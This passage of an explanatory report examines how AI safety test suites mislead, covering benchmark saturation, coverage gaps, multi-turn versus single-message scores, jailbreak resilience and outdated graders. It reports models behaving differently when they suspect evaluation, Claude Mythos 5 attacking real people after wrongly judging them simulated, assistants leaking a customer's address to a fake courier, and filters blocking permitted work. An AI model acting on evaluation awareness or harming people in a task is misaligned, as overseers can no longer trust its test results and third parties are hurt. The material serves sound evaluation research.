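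### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

The broadest evidence on saturation comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They studied 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly tests of ability such as reasoning and coding, and asked whether each could still tell the best models apart. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$, with the uncertainty in that gap:

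$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the gap}}$$

When the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, $R$ is near 0 and the index is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues counted 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error of a score is calculated. The usual formula divides $s(1-s)$ by the number of questions, $n$, and takes the square root. Akhtar and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{n}$ instead, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Take a test with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. Their method gives an index of 0.70, just inside the high band. The usual formula gives practically zero, so the test separates the two models easily. When they checked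 this choice, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order from most to least saturated changed little. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated. The index can also be high when the best models are all stuck at a low score, which is different from a suite at 300/300.

Hiding the questions did not seem to help, since private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy alone, but their sample had only 4 private benchmarks and 56 public ones, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Secrecy keeps outsiders from training on the exact questions, but it doesn't stop a company from training on its own private attacks, which is the more likely problem for a regression suite.

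Akhtar and colleagues state in their abstract that saturation rises with age. In the raw figures, 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months, but they report that this trend is not statistically significant. Age became one of the two most consistent factors only when they fitted a model that considered many properties together. Both results can be true, because another property may hide the effect of age in the raw comparison. Still, fitting at least nine properties to 60 benchmarks could easily produce chance patterns. The other consistent factor, the number of questions, is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

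Older benchmarks are probably somewhat more saturated, but the study doesn't establish by how much. The 42.9% figure may be more useful to a company deciding whether to trust a suite. It means that many tests had stopped separating the best models within two years, so a recent date on a test file is weak evidence that the test still works.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) add that saturation weakens the case for treating small score differences as meaningful, but does not prove a benchmark invalid.

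Some of the lost information may survive in the transcripts. For *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and other groups collected questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly. They had a judging model compare pairs of solutions, using only correct ones so that scores carried no information. They used these comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder questions, with about a fifth of the error of predictions based on scores alone. The method failed when judging models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

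That study did not cover attacks, but the idea seems worth trying on them. The pharmacy's assistant might once have refused the courier immediately, but now look up the address and hesitate before withholding it. The dashboard would still show a pass, but a person comparing the two transcripts would see the change.

### Models that suspect a test

Models now often show signs of recognising that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, examined a near-final version of Astra before release. According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model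 showed so much awareness and testing lasted only three days.

A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. Apollo's figures also need a comparison with real work. A model that suspects a test in half of all tests is good at recognising them if it suspects one in only 1% of real tasks, but not if it does so in half of them. OpenAI published roughly this kind of comparison for Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases in simulated coding work, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done.

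It is harder to establish whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, which examine the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judging model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice that Mythos 5.2 made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

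In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% in cases where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation. Awareness expressed in Astra's reasoning therefore doesn't explain its better result, though unexpressed awareness still might. Checks that rely on a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release testing that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

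A model can also be wrong when it says it suspects a test. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a model that believes it is in a test does not always behave better.

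These findings all come from other kinds of test, so they don't show that models recognize archived jailbreaks as tests. They are still a reason to check, and especially to check which clues a model relies on. If the assistant refuses a famous jailbreak because it recognizes the wording, it will also refuse when a real attacker pastes in the same text. But if it refuses because the customer lives at 1 Example Street, it may comply when the address is real. Old cases probably accumulate clues of this second kind, such as past dates, discontinued products and order numbers in a format the shop no longer uses.

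The pharmacy can test for this by running each important attack twice, once with the archived record and once with a realistic, current record for an invented customer. If the assistant reveals the address more often in the realistic version, some of the earlier passes depended on the clue. OpenAI suggests that evaluations in which models reason about how they will be graded can be treated much like contaminated ones. There is less reason to disregard failures. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By that rule, an assistant that gives out the address has failed the case even if it suspected a test.

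## What the suite does not test

The pharmacy's 300 test cases are all in English, and none involves a customer who asks how many tablets would be dangerous. The engineers wrote the cases when the assistant could look up orders but not cancel them, so cancellations are also untested. The assistant could fail badly in any of these areas and still score 300/300.

Coverage is the share of relevant kinds of attack and harm that a suite tests at all. To measure it, a team needs a written list of what is relevant. Such a list usually has several dimensions, including harms, attack types, languages, conversation lengths and tool permissions, meaning what the assistant can look up, change or send. Suppose the pharmacy lists 10 harms, 8 types of attack, 5 languages, 3 conversation lengths and 4 sets of permissions:

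$$10 \times 8 \times 5 \times 3 \times 4 = 4{,}800$$

Even if each of the 300 cases tested a different combination, the suite would cover only 6.25% of them.

Software testers have the same problem and often settle for covering every pair of values, such as each harm in each language. Here that takes at least 80 cases (10 × 8), so 300 well-chosen ones might be enough. But the courier attack depended on three things at once: a pleading story, several messages and a tool that returned the address. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 400 cases. A suite that grew out of past failures probably misses many of the pairs too, because nobody chose its cases to cover them.

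### The missing denominator

The pharmacy's total of 4,800 depends on how the team drew up its list. If the team counted a fake emergency and a fake police request as the same type of attack, the total would fall to 4,200 and the maximum coverage would rise to 7.1% with no new tests. This problem doesn't arise when programmers measure what share of a program's lines their tests run, because a program has a definite number of lines.

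The choice of denominator can matter far more than that. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract attacks from 932 research papers. They sorted the attacks into 507 kinds and placed these in a grid of four targets and six techniques. The six public benchmarks they checked test at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. None of them tests attacks meant to slow a system down or run up its owner's bill, although one published attack of this sort made a model produce 46 times as many tokens.

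But if each cell is weighted by the number of kinds of attack in it, the same benchmarks cover about 80%, because they test the most crowded cells. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, arguing that the higher one reflects what researchers like to study rather than what is dangerous. Their objection is fair, but counting all 24 cells equally doesn't measure danger either.

The list of attacks also involved a good deal of judgement. Iyer and colleagues added 106 of the 507 kinds of attack themselves, without an example from the papers. When a second model classified 200 of the attacks, it assigned the same cell as the first in 80.5% of cases. The grid contains no attacks that steal information through instructions hidden in outside data, although two of the benchmarks test for them. The classification rules may have put such attacks under tool hijacking.

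Lists like this go out of date too. Iyer and colleagues estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks contain something missing from their list. A team that never revises its list could therefore reach 100% coverage of the attacks known two years ago while missing newer ones.

*RACC* (2026) proposes a denominator that doesn't depend on a list of attacks. It extracts safety-related concepts from a model's internal activity and measures how well the test prompts cover them, individually and in combination. This requires access to the model's internals, which the pharmacy doesn't have if it rents its model from a laboratory. A new model would presumably need a new set of concepts, so coverage figures for two models might not be comparable.

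### How gaps widen while every test passes

Suppose the pharmacy's engineers let the assistant issue refunds. That adds a fifth set of tool permissions and raises the number of combinations from 4,800 to 6,000. Then they let it remember earlier conversations. If every combination now needs testing with and without memory, the total doubles to 12,000, and 300 cases can cover at most 2.5% of them, down from 6.25%. The dashboard still shows 300/300, because none of the old cases involves a refund or an earlier conversation.

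New abilities can require new kinds of tests as well as more cases. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that testers need to assess agents over a whole interaction rather than one response at a time. A grader that reads only the messages from the pharmacy's assistant could pass it for politely refusing a refund that had already gone through.

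New users widen the gap in the same way, because tests written for adults don't start failing when teenagers join. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, from August 2026, was the first of the company's cards to include dedicated tests for users under 18, although teenagers had been using ChatGPT for years.

OpenAI's mental health tests show how much worse a model can do on subjects that earlier tests left out. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported results on two new sets of conversations, one covering mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania, and the other covering emotional reliance, in which a user becomes unhealthily dependent on the chatbot. The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.273 on the first set and 0.507 on the second, compared with 0.874 on conversations about the intent to self-harm, a subject OpenAI had long tested.

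These sets are deliberately difficult, like the rest of OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, but the weakness was serious enough for OpenAI to act on it. An updated model scored 0.926 and 0.976, and OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add both subjects to its standard safety tests. Until then, a model could pass every standard test and still have this weakness.

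A regression suite is especially slow to fill such gaps because it is built from failures that somebody has already found. After the courier incident, the pharmacy adds the courier case and perhaps ten variants of it, so the suite grows mostly in an area it already covers.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, adds that which incidents get reported depends on who can report them, in what language and to whom. A customer who speaks only Bengali may never complain through an English web form, so the pharmacy may never learn that the assistant gave out her address. Fixing reported incidents faster wouldn't help her. Gaikwad compares this with Ross Anderson's 1993 survey of fraud at cash machines. Cryptographers had spent years checking the mathematics, which held up well, but almost all of the fraud came from faulty implementation and the banks' own procedures,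 which the cryptographers hadn't examined.

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment. He translated 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and sent both the English and translated versions to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. None of the English requests produced an unsafe response, but 35 of the 375 translated ones did (9.3%). The evidence is limited because it relies on machine translation and grading by a small model, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results. The 375 translated requests are also not independent, because they are the same 75 requests in five languages.

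The experiment suggests that a clean score in English is weak evidence of safety in other languages. But every request came from an existing list, so the experiment doesn't test Gaikwad's larger claim that automated attackers can't detect a harm missing from their list.

Translating the pharmacy's suite would be a cheap first step, but the grader has to work in the new language too. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) warns that models can grade English responses almost as well as people, but are unreliable in languages they handle badly. The pharmacy could end up with 300 new passes in Yoruba that show very little. If a Yoruba speaker checked even thirty of them, the pharmacy would know whether it could trust the grader.

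### Single messages and whole conversations

Some of the clearest published figures are on conversation length. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic gives results for single messages and for whole conversations, both without a system prompt and with the one it uses on claude.ai, its consumer website. The table shows the share of harmless responses to risky or harmful single messages, and the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

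| Subject and setting | Single messages | Multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, no system prompt | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) |
| Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai | 99.82% | 90% (± 6) |
| Child safety, no system prompt | 99.95% | 88% (± 3) |
| Child safety, claude.ai | 99.89% | 96% (± 2) |

A manager who saw only the single-message column would think that both problems were nearly solved, with or without the system prompt.

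Length alone can't explain the difference between the columns, because the two formats also use different cases and grading standards. For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. One inappropriate reply fails the whole conversation. The standard is also stricter than "harmless". On child safety without a system prompt, most of the problems were replies that fell short of the ideal but that Anthropic's experts didn't consider actively harmful. Each subject also has its own grading rules, so 63% and 88% don't show that Sonnet 5 handles child safety better than self-harm. To isolate the effect of length, testers would have to put the same request at the start of one conversation and at the end of another, and grade both replies by the same rules.

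Some failures occur only over several messages. In some of Anthropic's conversations, the user mentions a source of distress, such as losing a job, and later asks something that looks innocent on its own but could draw out information about a suicide method. Sonnet 5 recognised the risk about as often as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it acted on that knowledge less consistently later in the conversation and gave away relevant details more often. A test containing only the last message would miss this failure because it would leave out the earlier mention of distress.

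Comparing models within one column avoids the problem of different standards and shows that the two formats can rank models very differently. Without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5 had the highest single-message score on suicide and self-harm of the six models in the card, at 99.67%. Its multi-turn score was the lowest, at 54%. That figure has a margin of 14 points either way, so Mythos 5 may not be the worst of the six, but its single-message score did not indicate a problem.

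The system prompt's measured effect also depends on the test format. On child safety, the claude.ai prompt made no clear difference to Sonnet 5's single-message score but raised its multi-turn score by eight points. For Sonnet 4.6, the prompt was associated with a lower multi-turn score (85%, against 92% without it), and the single-message scores again hardly differed. A company that edits its system prompt and re-runs only single-message tests could therefore miss a substantial change in either direction. The pharmacy has its own prompt, so neither set of Anthropic's figures describes its assistant.

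Until March 2026, OpenAI's multi-turn tests used long, prewritten conversations seeded with bad replies from past models, and they graded only the final response. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 98.5%, 99.2% and 91.1% respectively, while the older GPT-5.1 Instant scored 83.2%, 94.5% and 84.5%. OpenAI introduced the tests partly because models had saturated the earlier ones, but GPT-5.2 Instant already had a perfect score on the new mental health test in the first card to report it.

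The scores of 91.1% for OpenAI's model and 63% for Anthropic's don't show which handles self-harm better, because the companies used different cases and different measures. OpenAI reports the share of acceptable messages, while Anthropic reports the share of acceptable conversations. OpenAI's score is compatible with very different shares of acceptable conversations. If each conversation contains ten messages and the bad ones occur independently, only 39% of conversations will be free of them, but the figure will be 91% if the bad messages all fall in the same few conversations.

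### Separating hazards from attacks

A better way to measure the effect of one dimension is to change it and keep everything else the same. Maple, Yucel and colleagues did this for jailbreaks in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026 by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The benchmark treats hazards and attacks as separate dimensions. A hazard is a kind of harm, such as violent crime, and an attack is a way of getting a model to help with it, such as role-play.

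The researchers chose 24 plainly worded requests for each of 11 hazards and sent all 264 to eight open-weight models. Then they put the same requests inside known jailbreaks and sent them again. They call the resulting drop in the share of safe responses the Resilience Gap. Overall, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The table shows five of the hazards.

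| Hazard | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Violent crime looked like the safest subject when the requests were plain, but it had the largest gap between plain and adversarial requests. The type of attack also mattered. Role-play and template jailbreaks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while tricks with encoding and unusual characters did so less than 15% of the time. A suite could cover both violent crime and role-play by including plain requests about violence and role-play about another subject, yet never test role-play about violent crime.

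The gap differed widely between models. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused, or they may have failed to understand the disguised request, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between the two.

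The grader is another source of uncertainty. On a sample that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It can't have flagged safe responses at that rate across the whole benchmark, or the reported unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9%. The labelled sample was probably harder to grade than most responses. Even so, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to grader error.

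Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out multi-turn attacks, images and agents that use tools. They argue that any benchmark meant for release decisions should come with an explanation of why it includes or excludes each attack and hazard, and of what remains uncovered. The pharmacy could state in a few lines above its score that the suite has no cases in Bengali, none involving refunds and none longer than three messages. Those lines would be more useful to a manager than a coverage figure of 6.25%.

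### How missing coverage changes the bound

A short calculation shows how much missing coverage weakens a perfect score. Let $c$ be the share of current attacks that resemble the ones in the suite. If these succeed at a rate $p_{\text{in}}$ and all other attacks at a rate $p_{\text{out}}$, the overall rate is

$$p = c\,p_{\text{in}} + (1-c)\,p_{\text{out}}$$

By the $3/n$ rule, 300 clean passes put $p_{\text{in}}$ at no more than about 1%. They give no information about $p_{\text{out}}$, which could be anything up to 100%. The upper bound on the overall rate is therefore

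$$p \le 0.01c + (1-c)$$

| Share of attacks resembling the suite ($c$) | Bound after 300 clean cases | Bound after 3,000 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.6 | 40.6% | 40.1% |

If a tenth of current attacks are unlike anything in the suite, the bound is 10.9% rather than 1%. Adding 2,700 more cases of the kinds the suite already covers lowers the bound by less than one percentage point.

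The calculation assumes that the 300 cases are independent, random examples of the familiar kinds of attack, which real regression cases are not. It also assumes that every attack is clearly either familiar or unfamiliar, that all successful attacks count equally however much harm they do, and that $c$ stays the same. Attackers who adapt will move towards attacks the suite doesn't cover, so $c$ will tend to fall.

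The 40.6% figure is an upper bound on the attack success rate. The true rate may be far lower, because training against familiar attacks often gives some protection against others. If unfamiliar attacks succeeded 5% of the time, the overall rate at $c = 0.6$ would be at most 2.6%. But the suite provides no evidence for that 5%, which would have to come from another source.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared the prompts in two public benchmarks with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Those messages came mostly from ordinary use, however, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

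So nobody can look up $c$. The pharmacy could estimate it by counting how many of the attacks it detected last month resemble a stored case, but the estimate would probably be too high because the pharmacy's monitors are better at detecting familiar attacks.

The team can still improve the bound by testing some of what the suite has missed. Suppose $c$ is 0.6 and the team draws 30 random cases from the unfamiliar 40%, perhaps in new languages or involving refunds. If the assistant passes all 30, the bound on $p_{\text{out}}$ falls from 100% to about 9.5%, and the overall bound falls from 40.6% to about 4.4%. The confidence level drops to about 90%, because two 95% bounds now have to hold at once. Drawing those 30 cases at random is hard, because they have to come from attacks the team has not yet thought to include.

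## When severity labels and expected answers no longer match policy

Even a suite that covers everything relevant will give wrong results if its expected answers and severity labels are out of date. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant tells the fake courier that it can't share the address, but that the house is the yellow one across from the station. Whether this reply passes depends on three things that the pharmacy can change without modifying the assistant.

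The pharmacy can change its rule on what is allowed. The reply would have passed under a rule that forbade only street names and postcodes, but it fails if the rule now forbids anything that would lead a stranger to the door.

The pharmacy can also change how it rates the severity of breaches. Perhaps the rule always covered landmarks, but the pharmacy labeled such hints low severity. Then a man uses one to find his former partner, and the pharmacy relabels them as critical. The reply failed before and still fails, but the failure now blocks the release.

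The pharmacy can instead change the grader. The original grading code missed the yellow house, but a language model with a good rubric marks the reply as a failure.

### Safe completions

OpenAI's earlier policy on crime required the model to refuse any prompt that asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or looked too much as if it did. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that for GPT-5, OpenAI began to judge the model's answer instead of the user's request. The model must now avoid "meaningful facilitation", meaning answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. If a user asks which tactics work best for car thieves, the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods. It should still refuse a user who states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

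The formula used in training shows how far the right answer moved. Each response gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A detailed guide to defeating a particular car lock might get $s = 0$, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A bare refusal might get $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview might get $s = 1$ and $h = 0.6$, for a reward of 0.6. An old test case that expects a refusal would fail the overview, even though OpenAI now trains its models to give that response over the other two.

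The new rule is stricter in other cases. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, a model trained on refusals, for the electrical settings needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. It refused when the wording sounded suspicious but answered in full when the same question sounded like an engineering problem. GPT-5 withheld the figures and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. A test suite built around the user's apparent intent could have stored o3's full answer as acceptable.

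A grader that applies the new policy might favour the model trained on it, so Yuan and colleagues also used outside reviewers who never saw the policy. The reviewers compared two models whose training differed only in whether it used safe completions or refusals. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

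A regression suite whose grader looks for a refusal will now mark many good answers as failures. OpenAI's graders check that a response isn't unsafe, so both a refusal and a careful overview pass. That avoids the false failures, but the score can't show whether the model follows the new policy. OpenAI defines the main measure in the Astra card, the "safe completion rate", as a check that the response and actions are not disallowed, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately.

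People who have moved beyond bare refusals differ on what should replace them. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a method for steering a model's responses while it runs, keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. A team that borrows test cases therefore needs to check which kind of answer counts as correct in them.

### Passes that enforce a withdrawn rule

The most misleading cases arise when a company drops a restriction. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 were meant to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models could not find. Anthropic says they also blocked many low-risk requests as a safety margin. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic kept the same safeguards except that it lets all users search source code for flaws. The safeguards still block searching compiled programs for flaws, a method attackers use more often.

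A stored test case might supply source code, ask the model to find a hidden flaw and expect the request to be blocked. The suite then reports a failure if Opus 5 finds the flaw, as Anthropic now wants, and a pass if a leftover filter blocks the request. tianpan.co's *The Eval That Quietly Went Stale*, a blog post for people who build AI products, calls this spec drift.

A false pass is harder to catch than a false failure because teams rarely investigate passes. A false failure at least prompts someone to investigate, but an engineer in a hurry may wrongly restore the model's old restriction or learn to dismiss failures in that category, including real ones.

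Deleting the case would remove the false result, but also a test of the restriction that remains. A better fix would be to request flaws in the same program twice, once as source code and once as a compiled file, and expect help only with the source code. A company that runs one suite on both Fable 5 and Opus 5 may also need different expected answers for each model.

The right answer can also depend on the user. OpenAI sets stricter thresholds on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods for users it believes may be under 18. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A test case about diet pills therefore needs to record the user's age.

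### New categories for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic changed its single-message tests in three ways for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released in April 2026 to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It added a category for illegal and controlled substances. It split the tests for disordered eating from those for suicide and self-harm. It also merged its tests on child grooming and child sexualisation to match a recently updated internal policy.

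Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests overall, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes almost all of this difference to the new drugs category, in which Mythos Preview responded inappropriately more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. This is plausible. If the set had 16 categories of equal size, as a later Anthropic set may have, a 20-point gap in one of them would lower the overall score by 1.25 points, close to the actual difference of 1.43. On the harder test set, which had no drug prompts, the two models scored 99.14% and 99.19%. The old suite, which lacked the drugs category, would probably have shown almost no difference between the models.

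Splitting a category can reveal a weakness that an average hides. Mythos Preview's rate of harmful responses was 0.42% on suicide and self-harm but 1.80% on disordered eating. The larger group of self-harm prompts would have dominated the old combined score. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic wrote new prompts for disordered eating.

Merging categories has the opposite risk, since an improvement on one subject can hide a decline on the other. Merging can also break a release gate. Suppose a gate requires zero failures in the category "child grooming", and the team moves those cases to a category with a new name. Every release then passes, because no cases are left under the old name to fail. A gate should also require a minimum number of cases in each category.

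### Stricter graders

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model behaved appropriately in 98% of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's experts also read the transcripts and found faults the automated grader had no instructions to look for. The model sometimes delayed or omitted a referral to a crisis line, presented itself as an alternative to one, or agreed with users' fears about asking for help.

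Anthropic then replaced the grader with two new ones, one for suicide and one for self-harm, that better account for these faults. The table shows how the older models' scores changed.

| Model | Earlier grader | New graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 98% (± 4) | 76% (± 12) |
| Opus 4.6 | 82% (± 11) | 64% (± 14) |

If the margins are 95% intervals, each model had about 50 conversations, and Sonnet 4.6 would have gone from 1 failure to 12. Chance is unlikely to explain a change that large, though it is harder to rule out for Opus 4.6. Other updates to the tests may also have contributed, and Anthropic may have run new conversations instead of regrading the old ones. To isolate the grader's effect, a team would need to apply both graders to the same transcripts, which requires keeping the transcripts as well as the verdicts.

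Sonnet 4.6 scored 98% in this category with the earlier grader and 76% with the new ones, so a company that required 90% would have approved it under the earlier grader and blocked it under the new ones. Mythos Preview scored 94% with the new graders, 18 points higher than Sonnet 4.6. Comparing that 94% with Sonnet 4.6's old 98% would wrongly suggest a decline.

Grading criteria can also become stricter about partial help. Anthropic changed its criteria when it replaced its tests on influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens on social media. According to its card for Claude Fable 5.1, partial help towards a harmful outcome now counts as harmful even if the model doesn't complete the request. A stored "pass" for a model that wrote half the fake profiles and then declined may no longer be valid.

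Some grader changes only correct mistakes. Before the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic and Gray Swan found and fixed grading errors in a prompt injection benchmark, which changed some published results for older models. Anthropic describes its multi-turn tests as tools for comparing models at a given time and says they are "not intended as static benchmarks".

### A gate that should have failed

Suppose an online retailer tests its assistant on a suite of 1,000 cases. The release gate requires a pass rate of at least 97% and no critical failures. The assistant passes 980 cases, and none of the 20 failures is labelled critical, so the release passes the gate.

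The retailer then opens its service to teenagers. Twelve of the 20 failures involve advice on extreme diets or help with buying age-restricted goods. The retailer had rated these low severity for adults, but its new policy makes them critical, so the gate should now block the release. If nobody updates the suite's labels, the dashboard will still show 98% and no critical failures.

A change in the rules can also reverse a test's result. Suppose instead that the retailer decides its assistant should answer some questions it used to refuse. Of the 980 passes, 25 are refusals the retailer no longer wants, and 5 of the 20 failures are answers it now wants. Under the new rules, the number of passes is 980 − 25 + 5 = 960.

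| What the retailer updates in the suite | Pass rate | Critical failures | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 0 | Approves |
| Severity labels, after the change in ranking | 98.0% | 12 | Blocks |
| Expected answers, after the change in rules | 96.0% | 0 | Blocks |

The assistant's responses are the same in every row.

The amount of work depends heavily on what changed. After a change in ranking, the retailer need only relabel the 20 failures to check whether the gate still approves this release. If even one became critical, it would not. The labels on the 980 passes matter only once one of those cases fails, so they can wait a little longer. After a change in rules, any pass may be wrong, so someone has to check every case the new rule affects. A new grader means regrading all 1,000 responses, although a program can do most of that.

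### What a severity review adds

When OpenAI tested GPT-5's faster model, it found a statistically significant decline from GPT-4o on requests for exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and judged them to be low-severity policy violations. OpenAI released the model and promised improvements in this category.

Such a review shows how much harm the failures could do, which a pass rate does not measure. Yuan and colleagues used a grader to rate each unsafe response to requests about dangerous biology on a four-level scale that combined how bad the harm could be with how likely it was. Of the unsafe responses from GPT-5's reasoning model, 14.7% were in the top two levels, compared with 42.7% for o3. The grader did not see OpenAI's content policy, so a change in that policy would not automatically change the ratings.

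It is risky to let people decide that a failure is minor when they work for the company that wants to release the model and already know the result is bad. OpenAI published its conclusion without saying how many outputs the researchers had read or what they counted as low severity. Conditions were better for a comparison in Yuan and colleagues' study, where three to five outside reviewers independently judged each pair of responses, in random order and without knowing which model had written which.

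A company that reviews only its failures will also get a biased picture, because it may find that some were less serious than they looked but can't find passes that should have been failures. Anthropic's staff read Sonnet 4.6's transcripts after it scored 98%, and their findings led to a stricter grader. The retailer could have reviewers read a mixed sample of passes and failures without seeing the verdicts.

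### How security databases treat old scores

Software security has dealt with outdated severity ratings for much longer. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known software flaws. Many entries have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has had several versions.

NIST mostly leaves old severity scores unchanged. According to its *CVE FAQs*, it does not plan to give CVSS version 3.0 scores to flaws published before 20 December 2015, and it plans a similar approach for version 4. According to its *Retirement of CVSS v2*, it stopped issuing version 2 scores in July 2022 but kept the existing ones. The database therefore contains scores made under different rules, though each score is labeled with its version and every entry has a public change log. A company that searched only for high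 version 3 scores could miss a serious flaw from 2014.

Rescoring everything would take a lot of work. In April 2025, NIST stopped giving priority to updates for flaws published before 2018. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, cites an estimate that this could affect more than 94,000 entries, about a third of the total. It also notes that major attacks such as WannaCry relied on older flaws. New submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would re-analyse a changed entry only if it knew the change materially affected its own data. Users can still ask for a review.

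The pharmacy, by contrast, could relabel its 300 cases in ten hours, at two minutes each. It could still copy the version numbers and the log. CVSS also separates a base score, which describes the flaw, from adjustments for current conditions and for the organisation affected. NIST warns that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". The pharmacy could make a similar separation by recording how bad it is to disclose an address, and separately how much worse that is for its own customers this year.

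Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the company's severity ratings to AI systems. Under the current scheme, a prompt injection that steals another user's data is "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and "important", one level lower, if the victim has to click on something. Harmful content, such as encouragement of self-harm, gets no severity rating, and Microsoft decides only whether such a report is in scope for investigation. A release rule of "no critical failures" under this scheme would therefore never block a release because of harmful content. Microsoft says it may update the classifications, but it sets out no procedure for re-scoring earlier findings.

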